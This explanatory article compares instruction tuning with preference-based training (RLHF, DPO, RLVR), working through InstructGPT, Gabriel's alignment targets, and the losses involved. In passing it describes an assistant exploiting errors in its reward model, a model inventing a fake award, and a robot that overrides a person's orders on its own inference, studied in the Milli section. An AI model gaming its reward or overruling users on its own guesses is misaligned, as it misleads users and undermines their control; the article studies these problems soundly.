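# Instruction tuning and preference-based alignment of language models: what each achieves

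## Two ways to turn a text predictor into an assistant

Instruction tuning and preference training are two ways to turn a language model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers to written instructions, while preference training trains it to produce the kind of answers that people ranked above others. Both normally start from a base model, which has only been trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web.

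### What a base model does with a question

To generate text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The model treats the user's words as the opening of a document, not as a request, and supplies a likely continuation.

The likely continuation of a question is sometimes an answer, but questions on the web also appear in lists, such as quiz pages and homework sheets, where the next line is another question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that might follow "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

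Real outputs look much the same. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, the base model OpenAI then sold access to, for a short story in French about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the behavior but did not cherry-pick the output. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google asked a base model to translate "The dog runs" into French, and it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

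A base model that responds poorly usually still has the relevant knowledge. Lambert gave two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, named Bush, added the dates of his two terms and stopped. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) likewise describes assistant training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that this training used less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training.

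Before assistant training became common, people used base models by phrasing requests as unfinished text. *Introducing FLAN* (Bosma and Wei, 2021) explains that, to find out whether a film review is favourable, one could write "The movie review 'best RomCom since Pretty Woman' is" and let the model fill in "positive" or "negative". This takes practice and does not suit every task. Paying customers who made direct requests could be disappointed. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might well begin writing phrases similar to the request instead of answering it.

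### Learning from answers

The most direct remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but on different text. The training software usually ignores errors in predicting the prompt, so the model learns to write answers rather than guess what users will ask. Developers wrap each message in special markers that show where the user's words end and the assistant's begin, a cue that ordinary web text lacks.

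Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each with an instruction in ordinary language. According to *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*, it differs from ordinary fine-tuning only in its data. Ordinary fine-tuning pairs inputs with outputs, while instruction tuning adds a statement of what to do with the input.

Researchers have long used a dataset of IMDB film reviews to train programs that detect opinions. One row contains a review that begins "Bromwell High is a cartoon comedy" and the label 1, which means the review is favourable. A model trained only on rows like this would learn to output 1 or 0 and would be useless for anything else.

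*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) uses templates, which are sentences with gaps for the contents of a row, to turn the same row into instructions. In one template, the question is "The following movie review expresses what sentiment?", followed by the review, and the 1 becomes the word "positive". In another, the question is whether the reviewer enjoyed the movie, and the answer becomes "Yes". In a third, the answer is "They loved it". Wei and colleagues also reversed some tasks, so that the instruction is to write a film review and the original input becomes the answer. Instruction data made by rewriting existing research datasets are called academic instruction datasets. The best known are FLAN, by Wei and colleagues, and P3, which Sanh and colleagues used to train a model called T0. Their great advantage is low cost,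 because the answers already exist.

Suppose a user types: "Write a two-sentence review of Bromwell High for our film club newsletter. We liked it." The IMDB row is little help here, because this request has no label to convert and thousands of different reviews would do. A developer can instead have somebody write one: "Bromwell High is a cartoon comedy, and our club had a very good time with it. If you have half an hour to spare, give it a try." An answer written for the model to imitate is called a demonstration. For InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI made from GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Some of the prompts came from customers, and the contractors wrote the others. When a prompt was not a plain instruction, the contractors had to work out what its author wanted.

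Training on demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, and it is also instruction tuning when the demonstrations answer many kinds of instruction. InstructGPT's first stage and FLAN therefore use the same method, but their tasks and answers come from different sources.

### Learning from rankings and from checks

For the same newsletter request, a developer can collect a different kind of data, called a comparison. The model writes two answers. The first is two cheerful sentences, and the second is a long paragraph that calls the series a masterpiece and credits it with an award the model made up. A contractor reads both and ranks the first higher. The contractor doesn't have to write a good review, only recognise the better of the two. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison also includes an answer to avoid.

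Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36, so a single sitting produced a good deal of data. They then used the comparisons in two steps, which together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. They trained a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that people preferred tend to come out higher.
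2. They let the assistant write answers to about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody had written or ranked anything. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

The second step also included a penalty for moving too far from the model trained on demonstrations. Without some restraint, the assistant can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, which only approximates people's judgement.

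Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler form of preference training than RLHF and needs no separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the newsletter example, DPO would favour the two cheerful sentences over the paragraph with the false award.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also removes the human ranking. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced it under that name. The model receives a reward only if a program confirms that its answer is correct, which suits mathematics and instructions with exact requirements. A program can check whether the newsletter review has two sentences and whether "positive" matches the label in the IMDB row. It cannot determine whether the film club will enjoy reading the review, so RLVR is not preference training, although it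 often uses similar algorithms.

### How researchers score the result

The film-review rows can be used for testing as well as training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an automatic score, which here is the share of reviews for which the model's answer matches the label. For multiple-choice tasks, Sanh and colleagues did not need the model to write an answer. They compared the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and took the most probable one as its choice.

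A test is zero-shot if the prompt contains the instruction but no worked examples, and few-shot if it contains some. Zero-shot testing is closer to how most people use an assistant, but it does not by itself show that a model can do anything new, since the model may have been trained on the same task. To check for that ability, researchers use a held-out task, a whole type of task that they leave out of the training data. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, testing a model on the IMDB reviews would mean removing every sentiment dataset from its training data, including restaurant reviews and tweets. T0 trained on the IMDB reviews, so they are not a held-out task for T0.

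No benchmark of this kind fits the newsletter request, because the request has no single right answer. Researchers instead show a judge, either a person or another model, two models' answers to the same prompt. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer. Two equally good models would each score about 50%. A win rate means little unless readers know the opponent and something about the judge, and a model can have a high one simply because its opponent is weak. Ouyang and colleagues chose a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations as their standard opponent, because it performed near the middle of the models they compared.

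The win rate reflects a view of what an assistant should be. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from Askell and colleagues (2021), who described an aligned assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless". It helps users with their task, does not fabricate information or mislead them, and does not cause physical, psychological or social harm. These qualities are hard to measure. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on their contractors' preferences to measure helpfulness. They could not compare a model's statements with what it "believed", so they measured whether the statements were true instead of whether they were honest. The made-up award in the newsletter example fails this test, however much the film club might like it.

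### A method, a target and the usual order

Instruction tuning is a training method, whereas alignment with people's preferences is a goal that developers can pursue by more than one method. Good demonstrations reflect somebody's idea of a good answer, so a model that learns to imitate them moves some way towards what people prefer, even without training on comparisons between answers. InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations first and then on comparisons.

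Papers use the terms "instruction tuning" and "RLHF" inconsistently. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre and Roberts, 2023) lists InstructGPT among the works that extended instruction tuning, while OpenAI presented the demonstrations used to train it as part of RLHF. A comparison of "instruction tuning" and "RLHF" may therefore be comparing academic prompts with user-written ones, or models trained in one stage with models trained in two. To interpret the results, readers need to know which stages each model went through and on what data.

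Current open models, whose developers publish their training procedures, mostly keep InstructGPT's order and add reinforcement learning at the end. Lambert and colleagues did so in 2024, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same sequence for two newer assistants. But *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through their training, and some of them are exceptions.

| Model | Training after the base model, in order |
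|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT on demonstrations, reward model, RLHF |
| Tülu 3, OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think, Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | reinforcement learning only |

One practical reason to put supervised fine-tuning first is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already produces occasionally. A model that responds to a question with more questions produces few answers worth rewarding. Lambert writes that most preference pipelines cannot run without some basic ability to follow instructions. The RL-Zero models show that supervised fine-tuning is not always necessary, but they are experimental variants trained for particular kinds of reward, such as correct mathematics or code.

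The stages have also grown, and people write less of the data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.2 million examples, including answers from OpenAI models, and its DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, some judged by GPT models. Some developers also repeat stages. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more supervised fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with preference-based rewards. Lambert reports that the leading commercial models go through many rounds of training, whose details the companies don't disclose.

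All this makes it hard to attribute a finished assistant's behavior to any one stage. Saved copies of a model from between the stages make this easier, and the developers of Tülu, OLMo and Apertus have released them. Researchers can test such a model before and after preference training to see what instruction tuning had already taught it and what it had not. Other questions need evidence from outside the training process, such as why a model that follows instructions might still fail to do what its users want, and when a good test score is misleading about how a model behaves in use. Arguments, mathematics, controlled experiments, correlation studies and observations of real use all bear on these questions, and they sometimes conflict.

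## Why following an instruction is not the same as doing what someone wants

An assistant can follow an instruction exactly and still fail the person who gave it, partly because "what the user wants" has several meanings. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. These often lead to the same answer, but not always.

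### Six targets for one request

Suppose a café owner types, "Write a five-star review of my café for me to post online." The owner has asked for such drafts before and always picked the most gushing one. The owner doesn't know that the review site deletes owners' reviews and puts a warning on the café's page. The café's customers have been complaining about slow service.

| Target | What the assistant does, according to Gabriel | What it does for the café owner |
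|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Writes any review with five stars on top, even one that mentions cold soup |
| Intentions | What the user means it to do | Writes a warm, believable review that would bring in customers |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behavior suggests the user prefers | Writes the most gushing review it can |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Explains the site's rule and drafts a note inviting real customers to post |
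| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Brings up the slow service, even if the owner would rather not hear about it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Declines, because the review would deceive readers even if nobody found out |

Gabriel finds a problem with each of the six possible targets for alignment. Following instructions literally can produce something the person didn't want, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got it. Intentions are a better target, and Ouyang and colleagues chose them for InstructGPT for simplicity. But a person can intend something foolish or cruel, and an assistant that understands such an intention better will produce a worse result.

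Revealed preferences are practical to use because behavior is easy to observe, but many different preferences could explain the same behavior. The café owner may like gushing prose, or may think that the site favors long reviews. Past choices also provide little evidence about what a person would want in rare situations, such as emergencies. People choose things that harm them, and some want to see others fail. People also adapt their preferences to hardship, and Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone with few opportunities may come to hope for little.

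Informed preferences are free of factual mistakes, but nobody can observe them directly, so a developer has to decide how to correct the preferences that people do show. A fully informed person may also still want something that harms others. A business owner, for example, might want a fake review if the review site's checks were lax. Serving the owner's interests instead doesn't solve this, because one person can benefit by harming another, as a thief does.

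Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that can combine the other targets. One such principle, from John Stuart Mill, lets people act as they wish unless they harm others. This leaves the problem of who chooses the principles. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding criteria that are only means to an end. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers instead rely heavily on preferences.

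### What an instruction leaves out

Most instructions are incomplete. A traveller who asks for a week's itinerary in China in July probably also wants to know about visas and the weather, but may not think to ask. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such requirements when the prompt leaves them out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions), included different subsets in the prompts, and checked the answers against all of them.

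The three models, including GPT-4o, met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when the prompt left it out. They still met 41.1% of the unstated requirements almost every time. This was true of 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as a warning about bad weather. So the models were much better at guessing what nearly everyone wants than what a particular user needs.

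The same problem appears with real users. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an assistant that searches the literature and writes reports. They picked out 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information missing from the first. The most common omission was the scope of the question, such as a period or a place (45%), followed by the right technical term (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). These shares come from questions that had already gone wrong, so they don't show how often people leave things out in general.

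Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three research assistants, one built on GPT-5.4. The answers to the vaguer questions met the original need less well. Their citations still supported their claims about as well as before, so checking for made-up facts would not have revealed the problem.

An instruction can be mistaken as well as incomplete. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Instead of rejecting the false premise, InstructGPT offered "many theories", including one, credited to "some experts", that eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. It then mentioned the lack of hard scientific evidence and left the matter to each individual. GPT-3 did no better, producing a dialogue about socks and the taste of enlightenment. The researchers suspected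 that InstructGPT's training data contained too few questions with false premises. Researchers are still working on this failure. *When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether models question users' mistaken statements.

People also expect answers to meet standards they don't mention, such as being true. InstructGPT's contractors took truthfulness into account, but the model could still hedge when the answer was fairly clear. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. It listed factors such as the weight of the ball and the material of the pumpkin, and offered outcomes from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The pumpkin would very probably explode. The researchers had told their contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters,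 and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general. They chose the sock and pumpkin prompts to illustrate these mistakes but did not select the particular outputs, so the examples don't show how common the mistakes were.

Unstated standards can also conflict. The contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user when producing InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers "really care about".

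The conflict is sharpest when the user asks for something that would hurt other people. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts that tend to produce offensive text. When both models were told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the two were about equal, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic text than GPT-3. Following instructions better made the model more useful to malicious users as well as polite ones. The researchers had decided not to train it to refuse, partly because the harm depends on the context. A customer who needs toxic sentences to train a filter that detects them might give the same instruction as a malicious user.

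### When inferring beats obeying

If instructions are this unreliable, a machine might do better to work out what the person wants and act on that. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* to find out when this is true. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know what the person values and has to learn this from the orders.

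Take a robot that fetches lunch. Each dish has features, such as its price and how spicy it is, and the person gives each feature a weight. The value of a dish is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The person usually orders the best dish but sometimes slips:

P(ordering dish *a*) ∝ exp(value of *a* / β)

The number β sets how error-prone the person is. As it approaches zero, the person always orders the best dish, and as it grows, the orders become random. With β = 2, the value in the paper's simulations, the person choosing between dishes worth 4 and 1 would order the better one about 82% of the time.

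An obedient robot fetches whatever the person orders. An inferring robot estimates the person's weights from all the orders so far and fetches the dish that best fits them. If the person has ordered cheap, mild dishes for weeks and one day orders an expensive, fiery curry, the inferring robot may treat the order as a slip and bring something cheap and mild.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's "autonomy advantage" as the average extra value it gains over simply obeying. They proved that this advantage is never negative for the best possible robot, because always obeying is one of the policies it can choose, and that the best robot always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by inferring what the person wants, although it learns more slowly because the orders are less informative.

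All this assumes the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose the person ordered the curry because it was the only dish without nuts, but the robot's model includes only price and spiciness. The robot then treats a sensible order as a mistake and may bring a dish that makes the person ill. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed.

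Unnecessary features did much less damage than missing ones. A robot whose model includes the color of the lunchbox has one more way to explain a surprising order, so it obeys more often, but it still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also suggest having the robot obey for a trial period while it checks whether its model can explain the orders. If the model often can't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this safeguard recovered much of what the robots with missing features had lost.

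A language model makes the same choice whenever it departs from the wording of a request. The theorems don't show how accurate its model of the user is, and that model may be based on a single sentence typed by a stranger.

### The case for taking instructions at face value

Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should for now err on the side of obedience. Their model leaves out another reason to obey, which is that most people would mind being overruled, even by a robot that was usually right. In the model, the value of a lunch depends only on the dish, so overruling the person does no harm in itself.

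An instruction is also explicit, so the user and the assistant can both refer to it, and a third party can check whether the answer complies. If the café owner dislikes the review, they can reword the request. Users have a harder time correcting a guess about their informed preferences when the assistant never mentions it.

Instructions also make a model's behavior more predictable. Yang and colleagues found that how often models met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. Models were also more likely to stop meeting unstated requirements after an update. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for example, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this.

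Yang and colleagues also tried stating every requirement in the prompt. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was given alone, but when the prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Newer models can probably handle longer lists, but the user still has to think of every requirement in advance, which the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study could not do.

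### Preferences as a target

Preference training seems to avoid this difficulty, because people only have to recognise a good answer. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. The argument is philosophical, though several of its points apply directly to reward models.

A reward model gives every answer a single number, so for any two answers, either one scores higher or they tie. People can't always compare options this way. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The options are good and bad in such different ways that the person may not prefer either, yet not find them equally good. A helpful adviser would lay out the choice without pretending to know which is better.

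Preferences also change. When they change because people learn new facts, an assistant could aim at the informed preferences. But people also come to value different things when they take up an art form or a new way of life, and then neither the earlier nor the later preferences are the correct ones. An assistant that serves someone's current preferences may also change them. Preferences also depend on other people. A parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent wants, while other preferences are the product of oppressive social norms, and a list of preferences doesn't show which are which.

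A ranking also doesn't record the reason for a preference. In the film-club example, we can't tell from the contractor's ranking whether the paragraph lost because of its made-up award or its length, and the two explanations lead to different predictions about the next request.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for limited tasks, such as planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people can usually weigh the considerations against each other. They also argue that RLHF, as developers practise it, isn't really preference matching. The contractors follow instructions to judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless, so their comparisons are evidence about a standard rather than about what they personally would like. For a general assistant, the researchers propose making that standard the explicit target and defining it as an ideal of good assistance that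 the people affected agree on. A good assistant would be unsure about what the user wants, respect the user's right to decide, and refuse to harm others.

This seems to describe RLHF more accurately than "aligning with human preferences", and it explains the pumpkin answer well. The contractors were applying a rule about humility, and the model learned it too broadly. But this description doesn't settle what the standard should contain, and so far companies have mostly decided that themselves.

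### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of a particular group, not "human values" in general. The contractors who ranked the answers were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the rankings also reflect the researchers' views. OpenAI's customers influenced the result through the prompts they submitted, and for most of the project OpenAI selected those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The researchers added that a customer may want something bad for its own users, such as a model that keeps them on a platform for as long as possible.

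The contractors whose rankings trained the model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, so the reward model often learned one person's preference with no data on whether others would have disagreed.

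RLHF also has to combine rankings from several people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that it in effect uses a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. Every contractor's ranking then counts equally, even when the question is whether a remark demeans a minority that few of them belong to. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that rankings from members of such a group should sometimes count for more.

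Contractors who supplied no training data for InstructGPT preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who did, so it had not merely learned the tastes of individual contractors. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors whose data they had. However, both groups were hired through the same two companies, so these results are weak evidence about the preferences of the wider public.

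The contractors had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each customer meant from the text alone, without knowing where the answer would be used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess might differ from what the user intended. Agreement between contractors can't rule this out, because two people may misread a request in the same way.

### Asking instead of guessing

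A human assistant who is unsure what somebody means can ask, but language models seldom do. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 family, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply given the question, even the models that requested clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

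The gap is large, but the models' ability to recognize ambiguity is less impressive than it sounds, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie suspect that preference training discourages clarifying questions, since raters reward answers that look useful. This is a guess, because they did not compare models from before and after that training.

Sampling several answers and looking for disagreement often fails to detect missing details in an instruction. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes a test on programming tasks with details removed. Depending on the model and the test set, all ten sampled programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks. The samples for those tasks followed a single interpretation and gave no sign that others were possible. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a similar finding that models operating software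 tools tend to invent missing details rather than ask for them.

Newer models also tend to guess when a request is ambiguous. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous requests from simulated users, who revealed what they meant only when the model asked or got it wrong. Across three sets of requests, the models avoided both wrong assumptions and needless or repeated questions in only 19% to 38% of conversations.

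This is partly due to the test's design. The test covers every reading of every request, so in one set 1,142 questions became 3,649 cases. A model that always picks one reading and answers immediately can be right in only about 31% of those cases, and GPT-5.4 scored 32%. Real users presumably mean the most common reading more often than that, so guessing should work better for them.

When Dutta and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to seek clarification, its wrong assumptions on the same set fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, the model kept repeating questions and asking about things that didn't matter, and the share of error-free conversations fell to 25%. The researchers then used the mistakes in 600 conversations to develop more precise guidance on when to ask. This guidance raised the share of error-free conversations to 39%, and conversations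 averaged 2.1 turns.

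## What imitation and comparison can each teach a model

Instruction tuning and preference training can produce different assistants from the same model and the same request because they minimise different losses. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on its training data, and training adjusts the model to reduce that number.

Suppose a model can give only three answers to the film club's request for a two-sentence review of Bromwell High. It writes a long paragraph with a made-up award 60% of the time, one dull but accurate sentence 30% of the time, and the two cheerful sentences the club would like 10% of the time. Real models can give vastly more answers, but three are enough to show how the methods differ.

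### Imitation copies the mix of answers

For a single demonstration, the SFT loss is

loss = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2) − … − log p(last token)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss includes only the answer's tokens. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so the loss is −log p(answer). The lower the probability the model assigns to an answer, the more that answer adds to the loss.

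Now suppose 100 contractors each write a demonstration. Seventy write the cheerful review, 25 write the dull sentence, and five are careless and include the award. The average loss is

−0.70 log p(cheerful) − 0.25 log p(dull) − 0.05 log p(award)

The loss is smallest, at about 0.75, when the model's probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A model that wrote the cheerful review 98% of the time, and each of the others 1% of the time, would serve the club better, but its loss would be 1.40. SFT therefore teaches the model to make the contractors' mistakes as often as the contractors do, unless the developer removes the bad demonstrations first. In practice, each prompt usually has only one demonstration, so the model has to learn these frequencies across similar prompts.

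A lower loss does not always mean better answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's first stage for 16 passes over their demonstrations. After the first pass, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose, yet people's ratings of the answers kept improving. The researchers chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer w to answer l depends only on the difference between their scores:

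P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to choose either. The judge chooses the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Suppose the award paragraph scores 0, the dull sentence 1 and the cheerful review 2.

The reward model has to learn these scores from the judges' choices. Its loss for one comparison is

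loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores both answers equally, 0.13 if it puts the preferred answer ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it puts it behind by 2. Ouyang and colleagues trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts. They kept all the pairs from one ranking together, because shuffling the pairs as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the best answer is good. But a judge can still give useful information when every answer is poor. Lambert notes that models can learn from pairs where both answers are wrong, if one is less wrong.

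The choice of pairs also limits what a model can learn. According to Zhao, if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the model may learn format or when to refuse, but not subtle points of accuracy. If the two answers in a pair are too similar, the labels become noisy.

A single score also can't represent every pattern of disagreement. Suppose three contractors rank the answers as follows:

- cheerful, dull, award
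- dull, award, cheerful
- award, cheerful, dull

Two of the three contractors prefer cheerful to dull, two prefer dull to award, and two prefer award to cheerful. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives cheerful, dull and award equal scores, as it would if the contractors had no preferences.

### Optimising against the scores

If the developer simply maximised the score, the model would always write the cheerful review. With its penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model, RLHF instead maximises

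average r(y) − β × Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

where y is an answer, p(y) is its probability under the model in training and p₀(y) is its probability under the reference model. The sum, over all answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows when the new model favors answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β is the price of moving away, and has nothing to do with the β for human error in the lunch-fetching robot. (InstructGPT's objective also had a term for predicting ordinary web text, which is left out here.)

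In the example, with β = 1:

| What the model does | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it is | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always writes the cheerful review | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |
| Uses the best possible mix | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

To find the best mix, define

best(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

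r(y) = β log(best(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

β log Z − β × Σ p(y) log(p(y) / best(y))

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p and best are the same. So the objective is highest when the model's probabilities equal best(y), which is the reference model's probabilities reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

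With β = 1, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 for the award paragraph, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for the dull sentence and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74 for the cheerful review. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities below.

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | SFT on the 100 demonstrations | Preference optimum, β = 1 | Preference optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award paragraph | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
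| Dull sentence | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Cheerful review | 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

A model fully trained with SFT matches the contractors' frequencies, whatever it did before. The optimum for preference training, by contrast, depends on the starting model. At β = 1, the model would write the award paragraph 28% of the time, although judges like it least, because it was the starting model's most likely choice. As β approaches zero, the model comes to choose the highest-scoring answer every time, and as β grows, it stays close to the starting model. In practice, RLHF only approximates this optimum, because no computer can list every possible answer.

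### Removing the reward model

DPO can reach the same optimum because the rearranged formula above expresses an answer's reward through the probabilities of the best model and the reference model. The formula contains the awkward quantity Z, but Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, and using the model in training as p, gives the DPO loss:

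loss = −log σ(β log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − β log(p(l) / p₀(l)))

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. At the β = 1 optimum in the table, the difference inside σ for the cheerful review and the award paragraph comes to 2, exactly the gap between their rewards.

DPO training adjusts the model most where it is most wrong, but the loss depends only on how the two answers change relative to each other. Suppose the probability of the cheerful review falls from 10% to 5% while that of the award paragraph falls from 60% to 6%. With β = 1, the DPO loss for that pair improves from 0.69 to 0.18, even though the model now writes the better answer half as often. If the dull sentence stays at 30%, the remaining 59% of the probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. Lambert describes this as a core weakness of DPO, though its exact effect in practice is not well known. Some variants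 add an SFT term to keep the preferred answer likely.

### Introducing new answers

Suppose the ideal review is written as a school report, a form the model would use only once in a million attempts. If 20 of 100 demonstrations use this form, SFT raises its probability towards 20%.

Preference training has far less effect on how often the model uses the same idea. Even if the school report scores 3, more than any other answer, its probability at β = 1 rises only to about one in 107,000. To become as common as the cheerful review, it would have to score 11.5 points higher. An answer with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its score.

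This is the theoretical reason for training on demonstrations first. But the example exaggerates the limit by treating answers as unrelated. Rewarding cheerfulness on one prompt makes a real model more cheerful on others, and several rounds of training can change its behavior greatly. DPO can also use answers from other models. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3 the preferred answers came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

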